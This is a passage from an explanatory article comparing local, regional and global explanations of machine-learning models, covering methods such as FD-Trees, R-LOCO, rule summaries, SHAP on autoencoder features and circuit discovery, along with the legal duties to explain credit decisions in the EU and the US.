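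To build the tree, the algorithm calculates the effect of replacing each feature's value in each case with the value from every other case. For 600 cases and ten features, that is 3.6 million numbers, which are calculated once and reused for every split. The same tree can be used for partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance, whereas GADGET needs a separate tree for each kind of effect. Laberge and colleagues prove that GADGET's spread of ICE curves is also a measure of the lack of additivity, so the two approaches are closely related. Both teams have published their code.

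To get this agreement, the analyst must use each region's own members as background data. For the lender's small-loan applicant, this removes the misleading credit for savings. However, the yes-or-no feature that separates the regions now scores zero in both, because it doesn't vary within either one. Someone who read only the regional rankings would conclude that loan size was irrelevant.

The missing part is in the regional averages. For any case *x* in region *A*,

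$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X\in A]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr)+\sum_j\phi_j^{A}(x),$$

where $\phi_j^{A}$ is the SHAP value calculated with the region as background. Take the lender that operates in two countries, and an applicant in the richer one with 6 points for income and 2 for years in the job. This applicant's score is 8 points above the overall average. Living in the richer country accounts for 5 of them, income for 1 and years in the job for 2. A regional explanation without the first number leaves out most of the gap.

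### Results on six datasets

Laberge and colleagues tested FD-Trees on six datasets with random forests and gradient-boosted trees, both of which combine many decision trees. They trained each type of model five times on each dataset, which gave 60 models. They then fitted nine FD-Trees to each model, using three measures of additivity at depths of one, two and three splits.

Dividing the data in any way, even at random, makes explanations agree better, because predictions vary less within a region, which shrinks both the scores and the differences between them. The researchers therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's predictions. The ordinary trees produced by far the smallest scores. FD-Trees still reduced the disagreement more than either alternative, by a statistically significant margin, so smaller scores cannot explain the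 whole improvement.

The three measures of additivity often did equally well. In the seven of twelve comparisons where they differed significantly, the best measure was the one that directly minimises the gap between partial dependence and local permutation scores. This is not very surprising, since the test measured disagreement between explanations. The experiments showed that the trees do what their designers intended, but did not test whether regional explanations help people understand a model better.

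The regions themselves are more informative than the disagreement scores.

| Data | Main division | What the regions revealed |
|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | Married or unmarried | Being older lowers the prediction for married people but not for unmarried people |
| Bicycle rentals | Working day or not | Temperature has little effect in the early morning |
| Calls by a Portuguese bank | Type of phone contact known or unknown | Day and month still interact strongly when the type is known |
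| Credit at a Taiwanese bank | September payment late or not | The effect of a late August payment changes direction |
| Californian house prices | Latitude and longitude | Four areas, each with one of four large cities |
| Simulated robot arm | Joint angles | Methods still disagree in some of eight regions |

In the most striking case, the Taiwanese one, a late payment in August raises the prediction for clients who paid on time in September and lowers it for clients who were late again. The researchers admit they cannot fully explain this behaviour, which also involves negative bills. A regional explanation can locate odd behaviour like this without showing whether it reflects the clients, the data or a fault in the model.

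The same team worked with the helicopter maker Bell Textron on a neural network that predicts the load on a part needing frequent inspection. FD-Trees identified flight conditions in which global explanations of this model were more reliable. For the bank's phone calls, Laberge and colleagues suggest that it may be safer not to explain predictions in regions where the methods still disagree. That would be sensible for an engineer, who can examine the model another way, but not possible for a bank that owes every applicant a reason.

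### Too many regions or too few

The lender's model is an easy case because its boundary is sharp. Dividing the data into regions never completely removes a smooth interaction. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, both spread evenly between −1 and 1. Dividing one of them at zero leaves a quarter of the interaction's variance, and four equal regions leave a sixteenth. In general, *k* equal regions leave $1/k^2$, so removing 99 per cent takes ten regions. Herbinger and colleagues got a similar result in a simulation whose only interaction was a product of this kind. A median of four regions removed 94 per cent of the spread for one feature and 84 per cent for the other.

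They also prove that GADGET can remove all the spread with enough splits, if it is allowed to split on every feature that interacts with those being explained. When an interaction is smooth, this can require a separate region for nearly every case, which amounts to a list of local explanations. They recommend the method for interactions that are not too local.

Tree algorithms can also stop too early because they choose one split at a time. Suppose extra income raises the score for homeowners in cities and for renters in the countryside, and lowers it by the same amount for everyone else, with equal numbers in all four groups. When the tree is used to find regions for the effect of income, splitting by either home ownership or location leaves as many rising curves as falling ones in each half. An algorithm that requires an immediate improvement therefore stops before making any split, although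 two levels of splits would separate the groups. Laberge and colleagues mention searching several splits ahead as a possible remedy, which would take more computing time.

More regions also give users more to read. Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that users must understand a description of each region as well as the model's behaviour inside it. In a test on spam email with 57 features, Herbinger and colleagues removed features with little spread and then applied PINT, which left 12 features and five regions. They count this as a cut from 57 plots to 12, but plotting every feature in every region takes 60 curves, and the five regions removed only 67 per cent of the spread.

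Small samples also limit the number of regions. Dividing 600 cases into eight regions leaves an average of 75 in each, and some will have far fewer. Laberge and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of various sizes and checked whether the trees grouped the cases in the same way. With a single split, the regions for the census and bicycle data were extremely stable. The other datasets needed larger samples for even the first split to be stable, and 600 cases may have been too few for the robot arm data.

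This test kept the model fixed and changed only the sample used to grow the tree. Retraining the model could move the regions further, since equally accurate models can learn different interactions. Even if the boundary is stable, defendants aged 31 and 33 fall on different sides of GADGET's first split, so their explanations come from different curves although the model may treat them almost identically. Laberge and colleagues warn against mistaking such jumps between explanations for jumps in the model.

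### Grouping people by lost accuracy

R-LOCO, the method that Amoukou and Brunel propose in *Regional Explanations*, drops the requirement that a short condition should define each group. It builds on leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), and on their theorem that SHAP can credit a feature which played no part in a prediction. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on all the features, and another model without each feature in turn.
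2. For every case, record how much the prediction worsens when each feature is missing. This gives a list with one number per feature.
3. Cluster the cases whose lists are similar.
4. Average the lists within each cluster, and use these averages as the explanation for every member.

The lender's small-loan applicant has income of +2 and savings of +8, and the model predicts 2. Without income, the best prediction is the average, 0, and the squared error is 4. Without savings, the prediction is still 2 and the error is 0. Without the loan size, the prediction is (2 + 8)/2 = 5 and the error is 9. The exact scores are therefore 4 for income, 0 for savings and 9 for loan size. The score of 0 for savings corrects SHAP's mistake in this case.

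If income and savings each have a variance of 1 and the cluster contains exactly the small-loan applicants, the averages are 1 for income, 0 for savings and 0.5 for loan size. Every small-loan applicant would receive these scores, including one whose income was exactly average. The scores also have no sign, so they would not show an applicant whether income had helped or hurt.

Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one region of a piecewise linear model, its scores for features that do not define the regions depend only on that region's formula. They state the theorem more broadly, but it does not hold for the lender's loan size, which defines the regions. If the lender multiplied savings by 10 for large loans, the small-loan applicants' average score for loan size would rise from 0.5 to 25.25, although their own predictions would not change. When a cluster contains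 some cases from another region, the error grows in proportion to their share.

They tested the method on three simulated models in which some features determine which formula applies, and excluded these features from the scoring. The table shows the share of truly active features that each method ranked at the top, over 50 runs. The last row shows the share expected from random guessing.

| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Products of features |
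|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO with groups from a tree | 90% | 73% | 50% |
| R-LOCO with groups from the inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| LOCO, one global ranking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Random guessing | 40% | 33% | 50% |

R-LOCO clearly recovers local importance well when the clusters are good, but some of its lead over SHAP probably comes from how the researchers ran or scored the comparison. SHAP's result for the linear model is far below what exact SHAP values should achieve, and its results for the other two models are slightly worse than chance.

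The number of clusters made little difference in the linear model, where R-LOCO found 96 to 98 per cent of the active features with anything from 2 to 20 clusters. For the products, R-LOCO found only 57 to 64 per cent with clusters chosen in the same way.

A list of the cases in a cluster doesn't show what they have in common. Amoukou and Brunel suggest fitting a decision tree afterwards to predict which cluster each case belongs to. In the linear model, this tree correctly split first on the feature that switches between the formulas. Using a tree to form the groups in the first place gives readable conditions directly, but in this experiment it performed much worse on the products, where it matched random guessing.

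R-LOCO can also merge groups with opposite effects. Suppose the prediction is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative. Removing either feature produces a squared error of $x_2^2$ in both groups, so the lists are identical and no clustering algorithm could separate the groups. Amoukou and Brunel, who give this example, propose adding the signed change in the prediction to each list, which separates the groups in this example.

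A new applicant's outcome is still unknown, so they have to be assigned to a cluster by their inputs. The published formula chooses the cluster with the smallest total distance between the applicant and its members. Taken literally, this favours small clusters. It would choose a cluster of ten members at a distance of 5, which total 50, over a cluster of 100 members at a distance of 1, which total 100. Averaging the distances would fix that. A harder problem is that people in the same cluster may have quite different inputs, so distance may be a poor guide to where a new applicant belongs.

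*Regional Explanations* also compares R-LOCO with FD-Trees on two real datasets, about diabetes and California house prices. It sets each method's highest-ranked features to zero and measures how much the model's error grows. On the diabetes data, R-LOCO did best, followed by FD-Trees. On the house price data, R-LOCO was better at picking the top three features, while FD-Trees were slightly better for lower-ranked features. Grouping people by their SHAP values did not improve on plain SHAP on the diabetes data.

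The test suits R-LOCO, which ranks features by how much accuracy the model loses without them, while FD-Trees aim for agreement between methods. Setting a feature to zero is also a crude way to remove it, because unless the data are rescaled first, a latitude of zero places a Californian district on the equator. Two datasets and one test are not enough to determine which method finds better regions.

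On the house price data, R-LOCO took 33.5 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to explain the test cases. SHAP took 20.7 seconds in total, and LIME took 34.7. The preparation is worthwhile for a lender that explains thousands of predictions from the same model. However, R-LOCO used up to 2.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 7 megabytes for SHAP.

### Rules with no past exceptions

*Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2023) explains credit decisions with rules instead of scores averaged over a group. Each rule is a short list of conditions that the applicant meets, and the model must have made the same prediction for every past case that meets them. The number of such cases is the rule's support.

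One of their rules, which Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023) quote, comes from data published by the credit-scoring company FICO. It covers the 594 people with an external risk estimate of at most 63 and an average of at most 48 months on file. The model predicted that all of them would default.

To build a rule for a rejected applicant, the algorithm lists conditions that the applicant meets, each of which rules out some of the approved applicants. It must then choose as few conditions as possible so that every approved applicant fails at least one. This is the minimum set cover problem, and no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. A variant of the task looks for the rule with the largest support. Rudin and Shaposhnik report that their method, which works for any type of model, produces short rules for several models of the FICO data in seconds.

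In the bank's linear model, a rule for applicant B might be that the bank rejected every past applicant with at least four missed payments and an income of $58,000 or less. B could check this against the bank's records, and the rule would not depend on the choice of background data. SHAP values don't provide a rule like this, because another applicant with the same income and missed payments can have a different explanation if the model contains interactions.

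The guarantee covers only past cases. An applicant with exactly four missed payments and an income of $58,000 scores 37 plus one point for each year in their job, so someone with 23 years in the job would score 60 and get the loan. The rule would still count as consistent if no such person had applied before. A consistent rule is therefore weaker than a sufficient set of features, which fixes the prediction regardless of the other features' values.

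A large support makes exceptions less likely. If a rule fixed in advance had no exceptions in 594 random cases, its true exception rate would probably be below about 0.5 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). With ten cases, the rate could be as high as 26 per cent. But the algorithm searches through many rules for one without exceptions, so the real rates may be higher than these figures. Rules with tiny support are easy to find, because adding enough conditions eventually excludes everyone but the applicant.

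A rule may even mention a feature that the model ignores. If every applicant from one postcode happened to have missed payments and was rejected, "lives in this postcode" would be a consistent rule, although the postcode has a coefficient of zero. An earlier paper on the approach, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), describes the rules as summaries of patterns in the predictions, not attempts to reproduce the model. Its interactive display shows them next to the factors that contributed most to the prediction and some similar past cases. This seems wise, since a rejected applicant who saw only the postcode rule might move house without improving their chances of approval.

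Requiring a rule to have no exceptions can reduce the number of people it covers. If the model had approved one of the 594 people in the FICO example, the algorithm would have had to discard the rule or add a condition, which might have excluded hundreds of others. Peng and colleagues relax the requirement to find rules with greater support. A rule that holds for 593 of 594 people would probably be more informative to an applicant than a perfect rule that holds for 20, as long as the letter mentions the exception.

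## Local and global attributions in neural networks and language models

The income column in the bank's data means the same thing in every row, so its average attribution score describes a single feature. Pixels and text positions have no such fixed meaning. A pixel near the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a horse's ear in the next, and position 12 of a sentence may hold "not" or a comma. Averaging the scores for that pixel or position therefore mixes unrelated things.

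An analyst could instead treat each word in the vocabulary as a feature. "Not" means much the same thing in every sentence, but most sentences don't contain it. Past bankruptcy was an exception in the bank's data because few applicants had one, whereas nearly every feature in text is that rare.

The features a network learns are also rarely active. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable topic or type of phrase, so they keep their meaning from one sentence to the next, but only a small share are active in any one sentence.

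### SHAP values for internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether local or global scores better predict what autoencoder features do. They used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers to predict whether a film review sentence was positive from the features active at its last token. The first, a linear classifier, was right 76 per cent of the time. The second, a small neural network, used only the 116 features that were each active in at least 5 per cent of sentences. The average sentence activated only 23 of them.

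A feature's local score was its SHAP value for one sentence, and its global score was its mean signed SHAP value over 2,000 sentences. To measure a feature's effect, the researchers switched it off inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. In each of 100 sentences, they tested the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores. The table shows the average rank correlation between scores and effects, first for absolute values and then for signed values.

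| Comparison | Linear: local | Linear: global | Network: local | Network: global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, all candidates | +0.414 | −0.269 | +0.345 | −0.223 |
| Size, active features only | +0.202 | +0.285 | +0.077 | +0.371 |
| Direction, all candidates | +0.135 | −0.158 | +0.102 | −0.239 |
| Direction, active features only | +0.144 | −0.311 | +0.094 | −0.438 |

With all candidates included, local scores predicted the size of the effects better than global scores in all 100 sentences. But switching off a feature that is already inactive has no effect. Local scores are usually small for inactive features, while a feature's global score is the same in every sentence. Most of the features with the largest global scores were inactive in any given sentence, so global scores predicted large effects where none were possible.

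An invented example with four features shows how much this matters.

| Feature | Active? | Size of effect | Local score | Global score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | No | 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| D | No | 0 | 0.1 | 3 |

The rank correlation with the effects is 0.78 for the local scores and −0.74 for the global scores. Yet the global scores rank the two active features correctly, while the local scores reverse them.

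In the real data, local scores also lost their advantage on effect size once the researchers compared only active features. Global scores were slightly ahead for the linear classifier, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.066), and clearly ahead for the neural network. Local scores still contained some information beyond how active a feature was, since they correlated with effect size at 0.18 and 0.15 after controlling for activation.

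On direction, local scores kept their advantage among active features, in 88 of the 100 sentences for the linear classifier and 92 for the network. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. For this particular average, the arithmetic makes that almost inevitable, because signed SHAP values average to zero when the background data come from the same population. For the linear classifier, the global score of feature *j* is

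$$\Phi_j=w_j\,(m_j-b_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $m_j$ its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and $b_j$ its mean activation in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference between the means is sampling error, and its sign is close to random. Its size is still informative, because the error tends to be larger for features that vary more, and the weight then multiplies it. This would explain why the global scores predicted size fairly well but not direction.

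The negative correlations for direction are weak evidence that global scores give the wrong direction, because all 100 sentences used the same global scores and both classifiers used the same background sentences. Another background sample might have produced positive correlations.

A different global score, such as the linear classifier's weights, can preserve direction. When the researchers increased each of the 116 features in turn, the weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.05 for the mean signed SHAP values.

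Even the local correlations were low, perhaps partly because the scores explained the classifiers while the effects were measured on GPT-2, which may use the features differently. Methods could also agree with each other without being accurate. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods ranked the features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but none significantly predicted the direction of the effects.

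In another test, the researchers either deleted the only emotional word from a sentence or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then checked whether the features with high scores were the ones whose activation had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, local and global scores both reached 0.79 for additions, but only 0.52 and 0.51 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features. Word position may also have contributed, because the researchers read the features at the end of the sentence. The added word was always next to the end, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

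### Clustering local explanations

Averages can also hide that a model reaches the same answer in different ways. In 2019, two teams proposed clustering local explanations to find these strategies, much as later regional methods did for tabular data.

Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, introduced, treats each local attribution as a weighted ranking:

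1. Drop the signs and rescale each set of scores so that it adds up to one.
2. Measure the distance between every two rankings. Each pair of features that they put in opposite orders adds to the distance, and pairs with high scores add more.
3. Cluster the rankings, and represent each cluster by its most central member.
4. Report these central rankings along with the number of cases in each cluster.

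The researchers tested GAM on artificial data with two groups of equal size. In one group only feature A predicted the outcome, and in the other only feature B did. For 2,000 test cases, GAM returned one explanation with weights of 0.93 for A and 0.07 for B, covering 953 cases, and another with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, covering the other 1,047. Averaging the two explanations by group size gives 0.47 and 0.53, which describes neither group. When A was the useful feature in 75 per cent of cases, GAM put 72 per cent of cases in the group for A.

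The differences were smaller on data about poisonous mushrooms. Spore colour was the most important feature for 54 per cent of the samples and odour for the rest, but on average the groups shared eight of their top ten features. Like R-LOCO, GAM can merge groups with opposite effects, because it drops the signs of the attributions.

Ibrahim and colleagues set aside images and speech, where a single input has no clear meaning. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues dealt with images in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). Their method, spectral relevance analysis, starts with a heat map for each image showing which pixels contributed to the prediction, then shrinks the maps to the same size and clusters them by similarity.

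They applied it to an image classifier that recognised horses. Some clusters of heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but others highlighted a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The tag was easy to find partly because it was always near the edge of the picture, so for this cue the same pixels meant the same thing across many images. A misleading cue whose position varied would be harder to find by comparing maps pixel by pixel.

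### Circuits and cancellation

Researchers now do similar work on the internal parts of language models. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The connections between them are called edges. In a standard test, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

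Many methods score an edge by comparing the prompt with an altered version that calls for a different answer. Let $M(x)$ be the model's preference for the right answer to prompt *x*. Let $z_u$ be the output of component *u* on the original prompt and $z_u^*$ its output on the altered one. The score of the edge from *u* to *v* is

$$g(u,v)\approx(z_u^*-z_u)^{\top}\nabla_v M(x),$$

where the last factor is the slope of *M* with respect to the input of *v*. The score estimates how much the preference would change if this edge carried the altered signal. The highest-scoring edges form the circuit. Scores from a single prompt give a local explanation, and averages over a dataset give a global one.

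Some newer methods first replace parts of the model with simpler, more readable ones. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a method, which holds the model's nonlinear steps at their values for one prompt. The resulting graph is therefore also a local explanation and may not apply to other prompts.

Signed edge scores need not average to zero, because each prompt is compared with an altered version of itself. They can still cancel, even within one prompt, when an edge has a positive score at one token and a negative score at another.

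Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this effect in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. They ranked edges once by adding up absolute scores and once by letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent between the two rankings. Sampling cannot explain most of this difference, because lists made by the same method from different parts of the data differed by only 3.9 per cent. Adding scores also favoured edges with small effects at many positions over edges with a large effect at one.

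Position-specific circuit discovery scores each edge separately at each position. This is simple when all prompts have the same form, such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". On that task, position-specific circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

When prompts differ in length, Haklay and colleagues replace positions with roles, such as the subject, so that the features have a common meaning again. The subject can be one word ("War") or two ("Black Plague"). However, the method still adds signed scores within each role and averages them over prompts, so some can cancel out.

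### From one prompt to another

Wu and Barez (2025) found in *Query Circuits* that a circuit for a single prompt often explains that prompt no better than a circuit averaged over a dataset. On the task with the two names, an averaged circuit with 1,000 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges recovered about 65 per cent of the model's performance on the whole dataset, while single-prompt circuits of the same size recovered less than 50 per cent on average. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first is for the dataset as a whole and the second is an average over prompts. Wu and Barez attribute the weakness of the single-prompt circuits partly to noise in the slopes, which averaging reduces.

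To improve the local circuits, they wrote nine paraphrases of each question, built a circuit from each version and kept the one that best reproduced the model's answer to the original. On exam questions given to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, circuits with 1.3 per cent of the edges scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The usual method needed about half the edges to do as well. Averaging the edge scores over the paraphrases did not help, possibly because it weakened edges that mattered only for the original wording.

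The best of ten circuits could match well just by chance. In one example, though, 66 of 500 edges appeared in every circuit, including the one averaged over the dataset, which suggests that the circuits share a core.

How much of a circuit is shared across a task's prompts depends on the size of the circuit's units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced circuits in five models for 1,000 prompts from each of six tasks. Each prompt's circuit contained the top 10 per cent of units, and the task's circuit contained the units found in at least half of the prompts' circuits. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of a prompt's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were individual neurons.

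For the larger units, disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neurons. Most of the shared parts are therefore probably not specific to the task, and the high figure doesn't mean that the larger units explain it well. In one model, Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features, which were as specific to a task as neurons but only slightly more consistent across prompts.

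Some of the variation between prompts is systematic. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) traced GPT-2 Small's circuits on 1,000 sentences in which it had to choose a singular or plural verb. The circuits formed two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. They argue that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible, since people can phrase a task in endless ways.

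However, a poor score on one prompt does not always mean that the model used a different mechanism. Wu and colleagues found a sentence on which a circuit's error was about 20 times the change in the model's own preference between the original and altered versions. The error was ordinary, but the ratio was large because the model's preference had barely changed.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also found clusters on the task with the two names. The circuits depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small and on the wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. As in GAM, they represented each cluster by its most central member. Comparing these circuits showed that one attention head in GPT-2 copied the right name in both orders but received different signals, which a list of components would not have shown. When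 the right name came second, other heads marked it as the second item of a pair.

A global circuit can combine two unrelated mechanisms without losing accuracy. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. They found circuits containing 5 per cent of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the table, a score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every edge disabled.

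| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does well on both tasks, so its scores do not reveal that it contains two mechanisms. Only 28 per cent of its edges appear in both single-task circuits, while 70 per cent appear in just one.

A circuit for one variant of a task may not work on another variant. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but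 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

They propose clustering the edge scores of individual prompts before averaging them. Clustering completely separated prompts from different tasks. Within tasks, it also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked on the other variant, but the resulting circuits clearly matched different variants in only four of those pairs. Random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also gave the algorithm the number of variants, which someone looking for unknown strategies would not know.

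A circuit found on one kind of prompt can help predict errors on another. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compared problems written in numbers with the same kind of problems written in words. A model almost always got a verbal problem wrong when it did not use its circuit for numbers, and sometimes got it wrong even when it did.

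## Which level developers, auditors, researchers and affected people need

Whether someone needs a local or global explanation depends on the question they are asking. A circuit averaged over many prompts can help a researcher predict where a language model will fail. An average is much less useful to applicant B, who wants to know why the bank rejected one application.

### What the law owes a rejected applicant

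In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This is a global explanation because it describes how the agency weights inputs in general, so CK could not learn from it which of her own data had counted against her. The score that the agency sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

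CK had a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result. The agency must explain, in a form CK can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It must also explain why the real assessment differed from the favourable score it sent her. The purpose is to let people challenge a decision, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons.

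The judgment therefore requires a local explanation, because it concerns one person's data and one result, but the words "procedure and principles" also require some account of how the system works in general. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggests that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

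Such an explanation is easy to write for applicant B, who scored 44 and needed 60. With two missed payments instead of four, and everything else the same, B would have scored 60 and got the loan. An extra $32,000 of income or 16 more years in the job would have had the same effect. The SHAP value of −28 for missed payments does not contain this information, because it compares B with the average applicant, who scores 72, rather than with the pass mark.

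In its judgment, the court does not specify which changes an explanation should cover. Suppose a lender requires both a guarantor and collateral, and an applicant has neither. Adding either one alone would not change the decision, so a lender that considered one change at a time would truthfully tell the applicant that neither would have helped. The court also doesn't mention feature attributions, background data or any other technical method. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), an unofficial press release, describes the duty slightly more broadly than the judgment does. It says people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them, while the corresponding paragraph of the judgment mentions only which data.

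Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a bank that buys a credit model, to interpret its output. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Most of this is global or subgroup information. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, which is closer to the local level. It also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, whereas the GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

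Article 13 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For systems built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these are among the postponed sections, so someone who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 could face a dispute over whether it applied yet.

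In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision, or tell them that they can ask for these. A statement that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and according to the official commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help. The rule requires a local explanation, but a limited one, because a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

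The commentary accepts two ways to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark. For a model that adds up points, these differences from the average are the marginal SHAP values under two choices of background data. Suppose the people just above the bank's pass mark earn $50,000 on average, have one missed payment and have spent four years in their job, which gives them an average score of 61.

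| Feature | B compared with all applicants | B compared with those just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −1 | +4 |
| Missed payments | −28 | −24 |
| Years in job | +1 | +3 |

Missed payments are the main reason under both methods, but income is a minor reason under the first and counts in B's favour under the second. The second comparison seems more useful to B, who wants a loan rather than an average score.

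Models with interactions are harder to fit into these rules, because a factor no longer has its own number of points. Suppose the lender who scores small loans on income and large loans on savings receives a small-loan application from someone whose income is 1 point below the mean and whose savings are 8 points below. The SHAP values are −2 for savings, −0.75 for income and +1.75 for loan size. A letter based on these values would give savings as the main reason for the low score, but savings did not affect the score, and saving more would not help the applicant get a small loan.

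### Reasons that change between runs

Even a lender that has chosen a method can produce different reasons for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives the example of Alice, an applicant whom a neural network trained on German credit data confidently classifies as high-risk. In one run, her top three SHAP reasons are savings, employment history and the length of the loan. In another, they are the status of her checking account, her existing credit lines and her credit history. The model, her data and the decision are the same in both runs, and only the random sample of background data differs.

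To find out where such differences come from, the researchers separately varied two random seeds, one for training and selecting the model and one for the SHAP calculation. They used three datasets and six types of model, and drew 50 or 100 background cases at a time.

| Data | People | Features | Main source of changing explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in Virginia | 45,960 | 8 | The SHAP calculation |
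| German credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining the model |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining the model |

With little data, retraining produced models that worked differently, so differences between their explanations were justified. With the large income dataset, the models were relatively stable, and most of the variation in explanations came from the small background sample. If a lender retrains its model between making a decision and sending the letter that explains it, the letter may accurately explain a model that did not make the decision. Variation from the background sample, by contrast, does not reflect any change in the model.

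Whether the explanations looked stable depended on the measure. The researchers compared the SHAP values numerically and compared the sets of top features using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. Two top-three lists that share two features have a distance of 0.5, because they share two of the four distinct features they contain. The SHAP values often changed little while the top features changed a lot. In many cases, the top features differed about as much as in the paper's random baseline, which randomly perturbs one common ranking. That baseline depends on the assumed amount of perturbation, so the result doesn't mean that the rankings were pure noise.

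Near-ties explain much of this. In the German credit data, one feature was clearly the most important, but the next few had almost equal scores, so small errors were enough to reorder them. The same can happen with the bank's linear model. If 100 random applicants serve as background data, their average income will typically be about $2,500 above or below the true average, which changes the SHAP value of income by 1.25 points. B's income value of −1 would become positive in about one run in five. The value for missed payments would stay within a few points of −28. A letter that gave B only the main reason would therefore be the same every time, but one that listed every negative factor would only sometimes include income.

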